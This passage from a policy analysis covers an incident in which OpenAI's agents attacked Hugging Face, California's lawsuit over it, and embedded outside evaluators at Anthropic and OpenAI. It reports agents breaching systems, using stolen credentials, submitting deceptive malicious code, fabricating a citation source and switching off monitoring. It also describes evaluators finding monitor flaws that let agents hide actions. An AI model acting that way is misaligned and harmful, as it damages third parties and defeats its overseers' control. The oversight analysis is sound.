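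To test whether the new set was complete, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This was a sensible check for accidental gaps but weaker protection against deliberate concealment, because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts and could have removed the same agents from each. The investigators saw no sign that it had done so.

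The investigators could not read every transcript themselves, since most ran to millions of words or word fragments. They gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents in the attack. One of these AI analysts described an episode in which an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators caught that mistake and expected that they had missed others. They found no case of the analysts lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed. Greenblatt later wrote that the analysts' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident", as Mother Jones reported.

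OpenAI also controlled what the investigators could ask. Their agreement covered seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added, and dates from 26 June to 13 July. It excluded:

- whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective;
- how far the security breach extended;
- whether the behaviour belonged to a wider pattern;
- how training had produced it;
- whether OpenAI had investigated properly or was planning the right repairs.

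The investigators also could not question the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from accessing it too. But METR had recently called for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the outside investigators' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private version had over 100. The investigators stated that any other removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

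Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls during drafting and editing. They stood by their conclusions, but the footnote gives readers more reason for caution because they cannot tell which passages would have been harsher without this concern.

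The investigation is therefore fairly good evidence of what the agents did, but very limited evidence of whether OpenAI had been careful. An attorney general needs to know about safeguards, warnings and management decisions, which the agreement excluded from the investigation. A commenter on the forum copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, wanted OpenAI to offer the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates plane crashes. If OpenAI did not, the commenter suggested, the law should require developers to submit to investigation after serious incidents.

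### Incidents that other people found

On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective showed that OpenAI's agents had written about 17,000 posts on a German software wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

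Reuters found that OpenAI officials knew about the wiki and chose to say nothing, according to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*. OpenAI said it did not consider the episode a security incident and had already reported similar behaviour. This may have been a reasonable way to classify incidents internally, but it left outsiders unable to check what OpenAI counted as a security incident. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a public store of software packages, only after others had reported it.

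OpenAI's agents also breached a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it on 10 September, a delay of between 10 days and about six weeks. California's complaint dates access to non-public data on Australian government websites to June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Australia opened an inquiry. OpenAI's detailed reports on the Hugging Face attack presumably did little to reassure the officials responsible for patients' records.

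On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, its term for behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can now flag an incident to the safety and alignment teams, which decide whether the public should hear about it. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks:

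| Track | Cases | OpenAI's target for publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | Need little further investigation | 6 business days |
| Minor investigation | Need some technical review | 12 business days |
| Large investigation | Complex, for example because they affect a third party | No fixed date |

The deadlines do not apply to the cases that outsiders most need to hear about quickly. OpenAI said it would have put the Hugging Face attack on the track with no fixed date, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). Complex incidents take longer to understand, but OpenAI issued a useful preliminary statement within about a day of linking the attack to its agents. The framework could have required a preliminary statement that quickly for every serious case.

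OpenAI released six reports with the framework. In one, from October 2025, a model could not find a source it needed, so it uploaded a file to the internet and cited it. OpenAI cautioned that the six reports were not a complete list and did not show how often such incidents happened. Officials would have learned more from the total number of incidents, which they could have compared with the number of published reports.

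OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* nevertheless names categories and deadlines that people can later hold the company to, so it goes further than a general promise to be open. OpenAI was also working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### From an investigation to a lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had already relied on OpenAI's promises when he learned of the attack. In 2025 he was one of the officials who cleared the company's restructuring in return for a binding agreement that included security commitments. One of these was an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

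Other states also demanded transparency from OpenAI, apparently before the August reports came out. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's office described their 15-state coalition in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The office wrote that OpenAI had "released" the model behind the attack, but OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it never meant to release. The Senate and the Federal Trade Commission also have inquiries, and the commission's covers several developers.

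Bonta opened a formal investigation in September. His office says it served OpenAI with a subpoena later that month, although IBTimes UK reports that this happened in October. There may have been more than one, because his later complaint refers to "subpoenas". On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court.

One of the lawsuit's two legal claims relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. His office says OpenAI had assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight.

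The other claim is public nuisance, a legal wrong that affects a community or a considerable number of people. California argues that OpenAI's unsafe testing exposed businesses, public institutions and internet users to harm that outweighed the social value of the tests. This claim does not require anyone to have believed a false statement, so the state could win it even if everything OpenAI published was true.

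California wants the court to make OpenAI monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the two named companies would owe at most $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The state may argue for a much higher count, for instance by including misleading statements. But the monitoring and testing orders and the lost profits would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

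No court had ruled on either claim by 17 November.

### OpenAI's words in the complaint

According to California, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), a republished NPR story, reports that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found.

Officials described the incidents in more alarming terms as they repeated the number. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents", and his office wrote of "at least 80 cyber incidents", as The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports. IBTimes UK notes that OpenAI had reported these cases itself and that nobody had separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been more like an agent uploading a file without permission than the Hugging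 Face attack. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing a one-line description of each incident.

Bonta's complaint also cites more recent OpenAI publications, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). In early October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off. About a month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The complaint's use of this research may worry other developers more than its other evidence, because a careful company might also publish such a general warning about AI.

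Bonta accuses OpenAI of telling the state too little. According to the complaint, nobody knows the full extent of OpenAI's violations because of its "lack of transparency and misrepresentations." According to CyberScoop, as quoted by The Vanguard USA, the state says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with a "smattering" of public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company had not answered detailed questions from Bonta's office about the attacks. California also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

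Those accusations are compatible with the long reports of August, because a company can publish a thorough account of one well-known incident and still be slow to hand over documents on the others. OpenAI may also have had legitimate reasons to resist some requests, such as protecting trade secrets or the privacy of other victims, and it has not yet been able to argue this in court.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He cited the detailed reports, the stronger safeguards and the reporting framework as evidence of an "extensive and transparent effort", and said the company would continue to work constructively with Bonta's office.

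### Why California sued

One possible explanation is that disclosure hurt OpenAI. The state quotes the company's admissions throughout the lawsuit, and would have had less to quote if OpenAI had published less. If other developers believe this, they will publish shorter reports and have lawyers remove any mention of missed warnings.

But OpenAI could not realistically have stayed silent about the attack itself, because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. According to Wijk and colleagues, some of the agents had contacted Hugging Face from an OpenAI server, so Hugging Face's investigators might well have traced the attack without help. The figure of 80 is also doubtful evidence that voluntary disclosure backfired, because OpenAI gave it to an office that was investigating the company and had the power to demand information.

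Another explanation is that officials objected to late and partial disclosure. The wiki, RubyGems, the Medicare delay and the complaints about the subpoenas all fit this. If it is right, developers should report sooner and more fully. But it is incomplete, because OpenAI quickly disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, and that attack is still central to the case. More openness after the attack would not have removed the nuisance claim or undone any false statements OpenAI had already made about safety.

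The simplest explanation is that California sued over OpenAI's conduct. Hundreds of agents attacked a real company for about two and a half days after OpenAI had missed several warnings. Bonta called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and that accusation would hold however the facts had become public. If developers believe this explanation, they have good reason to invest in secure testing but no particular reason to report failures.

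The treatment of other companies helps somewhat in choosing between these explanations. Anthropic and Meta have both said their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. According to The Indian Express, both reported incidents months after they happened, as did Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer. Coverage of California's lawsuit mentions no similar case against Anthropic, Meta or Google. If disclosure or delay were enough to bring a lawsuit, Anthropic and Meta should have faced one too.

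This comparison is only suggestive. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was also examining Anthropic, so OpenAI may just be the first company sued. The companies' incidents also differed in severity, and Google adds little to the comparison because the coverage does not link it to a similar attack.

On the current evidence, California probably sued because of OpenAI's conduct, and OpenAI's disclosures mainly made the complaint easier to write. The state may have sued so soon because it was frustrated with OpenAI's answers.

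### When reporting pays

Even if officials punish only the conduct, developers may prefer to stay silent, because reporting an incident guarantees a penalty that they would otherwise face only if somebody found out. The table uses invented figures to show how much this preference depends on what officials punish.

| What officials punish | Cost if the company reports | Cost if someone else reveals it | When reporting is cheaper |
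|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 10 | 5 | Never |
| Late or partial disclosure | 2 | 10 | When the chance of exposure is above 20% |
| The conduct, however it became known | 10 | 10 | Never, though the costs are equal if exposure is certain |

If officials punish only the conduct and the chance of exposure is 20%, a developer that hides an incident faces an expected penalty of 2, compared with 10 if it reports the incident. To make reporting worthwhile, officials would have to raise the penalty for a hidden incident above 50 or cut the penalty for a reported one below 2. The US Environmental Protection Agency takes the second approach under its Audit Policy. California has announced nothing similar for AI developers.

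Real companies have other reasons to report. Their employees may talk, their customers may value candour, and many of their researchers want to warn the rest of the field. Still, the chance of exposure varies widely between incidents. Exposure was close to certain for the attack on Hugging Face, but it must have seemed unlikely for a wiki that hardly anyone had edited in a decade. Nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message board that one of its teams noticed in late May.

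Penalties are therefore most likely to discourage companies from reporting internal near misses. Other developers could have used a report of that message board in June to check their own test environments before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But a developer that publishes such a warning creates proof that it knew about the danger, which a lawyer can use against it if a later attack succeeds.

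A lawsuit that relies on a company's own count of incidents could also discourage the company from counting them. OpenAI counted more than 80 incidents at least partly because it went back through its records. A developer that never searched its records could truthfully report two or three and look much safer. Officials who compare companies by the number of incidents should ask how many agent runs each company checked and what it looked for.

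So far, the threat of legal action has not stopped OpenAI from publishing. After Bonta opened his investigation, it published its framework and the six reports, then the October report on disabled monitoring and the November research that he later quoted. It has also agreed to let four outside groups assess its models. But OpenAI wrote all the publications cited in the complaint before it knew that California would sue, so its next reports will better show whether the lawsuit makes it more guarded.

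## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, just over two weeks after OpenAI published its reports on the Hugging Face attack, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the promise first, in an essay that urged the industry to slow the improvement of its models. Embedded evaluators were the first step in his plan, according to Clubic, a French technology site. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same, with "employee-like access" for the evaluators.

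That phrase sets a fairly concrete standard, because anyone can ask whether an evaluator could open the same file or message the same colleague as an employed safety researcher. Within ten weeks both companies had signed agreements with METR, so the same evaluator now works under two different sets of terms.

### Anthropic pays its first evaluator

Anthropic first chose Accenture, a consulting firm that was already its business partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), published on 18 September, says Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess whether they behave as intended. According to the post, embedded evaluators in general should be able to observe how a model develops during training, follow the decisions about its release, and verify that the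 company keeps its safety commitments.

Anthropic is paying Accenture for the first phase. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, which gives it some reason not to alarm them about a leading supplier.

Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, in building capacity for this kind of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their most demanding audits would cost several million dollars a year, so Anthropic could apparently afford to pay into a pool, although the $1 billion may cover much more than evaluations of its own models. Anthropic would find it harder to let somebody else choose the evaluator, which the Gujarat reform combined with central payment.

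### Six METR employees move in

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The Reuters story *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, published by CNA, reports that six METR employees have desks at Anthropic, company hardware, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks.

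METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the neural network). Anthropic worries about leaks because evaluators may also work for its competitors. It says it will generally try to share architectural details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

The exclusion of architecture could matter because evaluators rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, and some network designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read. METR might notice the effects in its tests, but it would need Anthropic's approval to see the cause.

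METR can publish its conclusions about risks, incidents and Anthropic's practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories that the two sides agreed on beforehand, and METR can say publicly that a redaction is excessive, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

Anthropic apparently did not hold this position at first. Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, the day before the announcement, METR published its own proposal, which asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

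METR is so far the only evaluator on the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- Tier 1 evaluators investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Tier 2 evaluators see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public.
- Tier 3 evaluators have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is on the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic may promote it afterwards. New evaluators start with less access while Anthropic finds out whether they are competent and can keep secrets. This is sensible for security, but it also means that an evaluator has to please Anthropic to some extent before it can publish without permission.

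Some of Anthropic's arrangements with evaluators do not meet its own standard for independence. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is paying Accenture, and it is in early talks with Hugging Face, whose owner, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers. METR takes no payment, but much of its research would be difficult without the developers' cooperation, which arguably counts as operational dependence.

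### The first test of Anthropic's terms

METR's review of 5 November appears to have been the first to draw on the new access. Within three weeks of the announcement, METR had used its right to publish to contradict Anthropic's public account of its own research speed, which showed that the right worked in practice.

The limit on redactions worked less well, because Anthropic still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. A narrowly defined category can still cover nearly everything relevant to a particular question. Details of how Anthropic makes its research faster, for example, are a small part of what it knows but most of the evidence on whether that research is getting faster. An official who relies on a promise of "narrow" redactions should ask how much of the argument they removed, and METR's right to comment on the redactions makes it possible to answer.

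### Whether six people are enough

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour early. Anthropic concedes that the comparison is imperfect.

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security firm, thinks Anthropic's arrangement compares poorly with bank supervision. He says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects the six outside researchers at Anthropic, who can read everything an employee can, to spend most of their time keeping up and to leave some things unreviewed. He would still rather have them than not, and wants their number to grow as the models improve.

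How much this matters depends on what METR is looking for. Suppose the team reads 5% of Anthropic's internal incident reports, chosen at random. If the company had wrongly played down 20 incidents, METR would have a 64% chance of reading at least one of them:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

If the company had played down only one, METR's chance of finding it would be 5%. A small team that picks its own sample can therefore detect a recurring problem fairly well, but would probably miss a single serious lapse unless an employee told the team where to look.

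The bigger problem with the comparison to banks is that METR lacks a bank examiner's independence and authority, which hiring more evaluators would not fix. A bank examiner works for the regulator. The bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiner, and the regulator can order changes when the examiner finds something wrong. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and nobody has to act on what it writes. METR does have the advantage of being able to publish, whereas bank examiners' reports are usually confidential.

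### OpenAI's starting point

OpenAI had worked with outside testers for years, and said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it wanted their work to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". But METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published summary. METR was open about this at the top of the page, but that would do little to reassure a sceptical official.

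OpenAI tried a form of embedding that summer, before Altman's pledge. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to attack the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. Someone accompanied them on site, and the devices OpenAI issued to them stayed in the building.

METR and Redwood found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards it has in use, but the two evaluators have not verified this.

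The findings are evidence of the value of access more than of anything particular to OpenAI. METR reported in March that one of its employees had spent three weeks earlier in the year attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring systems, and had also found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, skilled people who could read the code found serious gaps that a tester with a customer's account would have had little chance of finding.

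OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot. The public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. This time the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, but they said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

### Four assessments with four sets of terms

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Much of the detail comes from the companies' announcements, which the blogger thezvi quotes at length. The table compares the terms of these agreements with those METR has at Anthropic. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.

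| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged material and architecture | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and results, safety documents | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's own software |
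| Choice of questions | Broad: risks, incidents and company practices | Four agreed claims about subversion | METR sets priorities within the one run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Monitoring and debugging of training runs |
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff; talks with others need OpenAI's involvement | None on the published list of access | Pre-approved researchers | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
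| Funding | METR says it takes no money from developers | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | METR says it takes no money from developers | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Not reported |
| Publication | No veto; redactions in fixed categories, which METR can criticise | Two reports, subject to redaction and an attestation rule | Findings, after redaction | Findings, after redaction; nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |
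| Duration | No end date reported | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | Not reported |

Apollo has the most ambitious job of the four. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that models have not attempted it inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Each claim is specific enough that Apollo could find it false. Apollo will also have six people working for four months, or about 24 person-months, compared with about six weeks of work for the two researchers in the summer pilot.

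METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. It can look for failures that OpenAI's own tests missed. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment that METR proposed in October. METR and OpenAI also have a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but have not settled its scope.

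Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's alignment tests are, which is useful because many other safety claims depend on them. But Transluce cannot publicly report results for models that OpenAI uses only internally, and the Hugging Face attack mainly involved an internal prototype. In the follow-up planned for 2027, Transluce would also see how test results affect OpenAI's release decisions, which an official would probably want to know first.

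Goodfire's researchers will study what happens inside models during training, and OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience, so the work is barely an evaluation. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms it is supplementation, where an outsider contributes its skills. thezvi compares it to contract work, and cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a government should not count Goodfire as a fourth independent check.

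### What Apollo can do with a tip from an employee

Apollo may talk to OpenAI employees whom the company has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Apollo also cannot publish information from employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo establishes it some other way.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for two weeks. If Apollo can see the monitor's logs, it can check the claim and publish what it finds. Otherwise, it has to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI confirms the story, its statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark, because the company has put its name to it and could face legal trouble if it is false. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the evaluation's conclusions, but it cannot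 repeat what the employee said.

This rule is defensible because employees can be mistaken or repeat rumours, and a company should be able to correct an error before it is published. Apollo also has the right to report a refusal, so readers can see when the company has declined to attest to something, which many earlier evaluations did not show. An official who reads that OpenAI declined to attest to something about its monitoring should become more worried, though not certain that anything is wrong.

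The rule's effect on employees is harder to defend. OpenAI learns from a request for attestation what somebody has said, and it could often guess who, since it approved the short list of people Apollo may speak to. An employee with embarrassing information therefore has good reason to keep it from Apollo. If they do, Apollo never hears about the problem, and no refusal or redaction shows that anything is missing.

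Apollo's rules on redaction are better. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask it to remove material merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions and the reader's ability to judge them. OpenAI can also decline to share information with Apollo, citing technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Apollo has said its reports will list the questions it could not assess.

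### Whether this is what Altman promised

Critics said almost immediately that OpenAI's assessment was not independent. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research team and the employees they speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a republished NPR story, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

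Internal messages are useful because people write them before anyone knows what will matter. An evaluator who could search OpenAI's messages might have connected the agents' message board, which one team noticed in May, with the security incident that the company's leaders misread in July. An evaluator limited to an agreed set of records would have needed somebody to mention the message board.

OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet, and that it expects its relationships with the assessors to deepen. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

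The lack of standards explains why the four agreements differ from one another, but not why they fall short of Altman's pledge. Anthropic gave METR broader access a month earlier, also without standards to follow. "Employee-like" access hardly needs an industry standard, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can see.

OpenAI's better defence is that short pilots are a sensible way to begin, because both sides can find the security problems before anyone gets broad access. thezvi takes roughly this view. He calls the four evaluators credible and the projects worthwhile, but says they don't meet the pledge. He also notes that none of the projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Anthropic lists among the purposes of embedded evaluation. If OpenAI's second round in 2027 has broader questions and freer contact with staff, the first will look like a cautious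 start.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

Around the start of October, while OpenAI was still negotiating with evaluators, it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when, and put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he wrote: "To be clear, talking to METR was my job." He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply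 that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three sent a letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, saying Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They also urged the company to keep its promise on outside evaluators.

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. In the same statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said they were finalising contracts with outside assessors and remained committed to embedding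 them.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because OpenAI has not said what the three shared and the three say they don't know. OpenAI may be silent because it would rather not discuss individual employees. A company needs to be able to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even to a well-meaning non-profit.

But the dismissals affect the embedding programme whichever account is true. OpenAI's remaining researchers know that three colleagues who worked closely with outside evaluators lost their jobs over how they handled information, but they don't know exactly where the three went wrong. Their safest response is to tell evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the case by publishing what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules.

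Balesni also says that in the week he left, he saw outside evaluators negotiating over small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and says nobody had a good answer. Korbak later called Altman's phrase an "awkward overpromise". Both are former employees with a grievance, but the terms OpenAI announced in November are consistent with what they say.

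### Money, friends and secrets

METR can afford to turn down developers' money. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, much of which will fund the kind of work it does inside these companies.

Refusing payment has not convinced everyone that METR is independent. Critics including David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, think METR is too close to Anthropic because it emerged from the AI safety movement, to which the company has many ties. An official who shares this view will discount a favourable METR report on Anthropic no matter who paid for it. But that official should find METR's criticism of Anthropic especially persuasive, since an evaluator biased towards the company would have left it out.

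Financial and social conflicts of interest also need different remedies. A government or a pooled fund could pay Accenture in Anthropic's place. METR's social ties can't be replaced in this way, so the practical remedy is to have other evaluators with different backgrounds examine the same questions. Anthropic has begun to recruit some, but no other evaluator yet has the access needed to check METR's conclusions.

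Each additional evaluator also increases the risk that secrets will leak. METR works inside two direct competitors, and developers worry that an evaluator's staff could pass what they learn at one company to the other, even unintentionally. Outsiders also target evaluators. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys (a password that lets software use a model) and later probed its public-facing systems. The key only gave access to public models, and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

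Anthropic has dealt with this mostly through separation. Its METR team uses Anthropic's hardware under binding agreements, and even METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the team sees. OpenAI relied more on supervision during the summer pilot, with escorts and devices that stayed on the premises. Separation seems better for a government that wants candid reports, because it keeps secrets from other companies without putting someone from the developer next to the evaluator. It protects less well against an evaluator who intends to steal them, but a developer faces that risk with every employee it hires.

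### What officials have done with the arrangements

The Trump administration has promoted outside evaluation as a way to develop AI safely without slowing it down. Anthropic and OpenAI both link their programmes to the White House accord they signed in September. OpenAI said in its announcement that its assessments support its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But neither company's announcement nor the coverage names an official who has relied on an embedded evaluator's findings to make a decision.

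It may be too early to expect a government response to these evaluations. If work began in mid-November, Transluce will finish its six weeks at the end of December and Apollo its four months in March 2027. METR's November review of Anthropic is public, but Anthropic removed evidence from it. An official would need to see that evidence before acting on the review, and the reported terms do not mention any right for governments to read the full version.

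California sued OpenAI the same day the company announced its four assessors, so the programme is very unlikely to have influenced the decision to sue. OpenAI may still cite it in court. Apollo's work on whether OpenAI would detect subversion is relevant to the state's demand that the company monitor its agents, but as OpenAI describes them, none of the four assessments covers the demand for secure test environments.

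## Laws and agreements that call for outside audits

Anthropic and OpenAI invite outside evaluators, but neither company has to keep doing so. A law can require such evaluations, and can also reward developers for accepting them, for example with fewer inspections or some protection against lawsuits.

An audit has very different effects under the measures adopted or proposed so far. Under Illinois' SB 315, it fulfils a legal duty. In California, an audit is optional, but a court may consider it in a lawsuit. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, would make audits compulsory and let officials fine developers for many of the faults an auditor might find. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 calls for an outside auditor and a board committee. In the European Union, officials can test a model themselves.

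| Measure | Who is covered | Who picks and pays the auditor | Access | Who gets the report | What follows a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | Auditors; no developer has to have an audit | A developer that wants an audit hires and pays for it | Whatever the developer agrees to | The developer | No automatic penalty; it may become evidence in a lawsuit |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Developers of large models with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The developer hires the auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | State officials can read it; the public gets a summary | The auditor must describe material breaches, which the attorney general can read |
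| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer hires and pays the auditor | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The Commerce Department, attorneys general and the public, with redactions | Fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation |
| FRONTIER Act: risk assessment | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | The developer hires a verifier with a federal licence | Unredacted records, systems and staff | The Commerce Department and the developer, at the same time | The verifier recommends corrections; Commerce would write rules on mandatory ones |
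| White House accord | Companies that signed | No legal rule | No legal right | No legal duty | No legal penalty |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | The Commission does its own tests or appoints experts; under the code, developers choose outside evaluators | The Commission can ask for access, including source code | The Commission | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw a model, and fines |

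### How California's liability shield disappeared

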